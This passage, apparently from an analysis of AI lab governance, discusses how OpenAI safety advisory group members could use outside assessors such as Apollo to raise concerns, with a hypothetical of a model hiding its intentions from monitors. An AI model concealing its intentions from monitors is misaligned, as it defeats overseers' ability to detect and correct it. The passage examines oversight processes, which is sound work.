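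The assessors would probably not help the three SAG members in the invented case, who want to limit a launch because of weak protections against biological misuse. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, so they would not cover the lack of a test for how easily banned customers return.

A SAG member who thought a model was hiding its intentions from monitors would have a much better chance, because Apollo is studying that question. If the member is on the approved list, they could tell Apollo's team which model and test results to examine. Apollo could then independently confirm the problem and publish it without needing OpenAI to confirm what the member had said. If the member is not on the list, OpenAI will learn of the approach before any real conversation begins. Given what Korbak and Balesni say happened to them, it would be wise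 to get written permission first.
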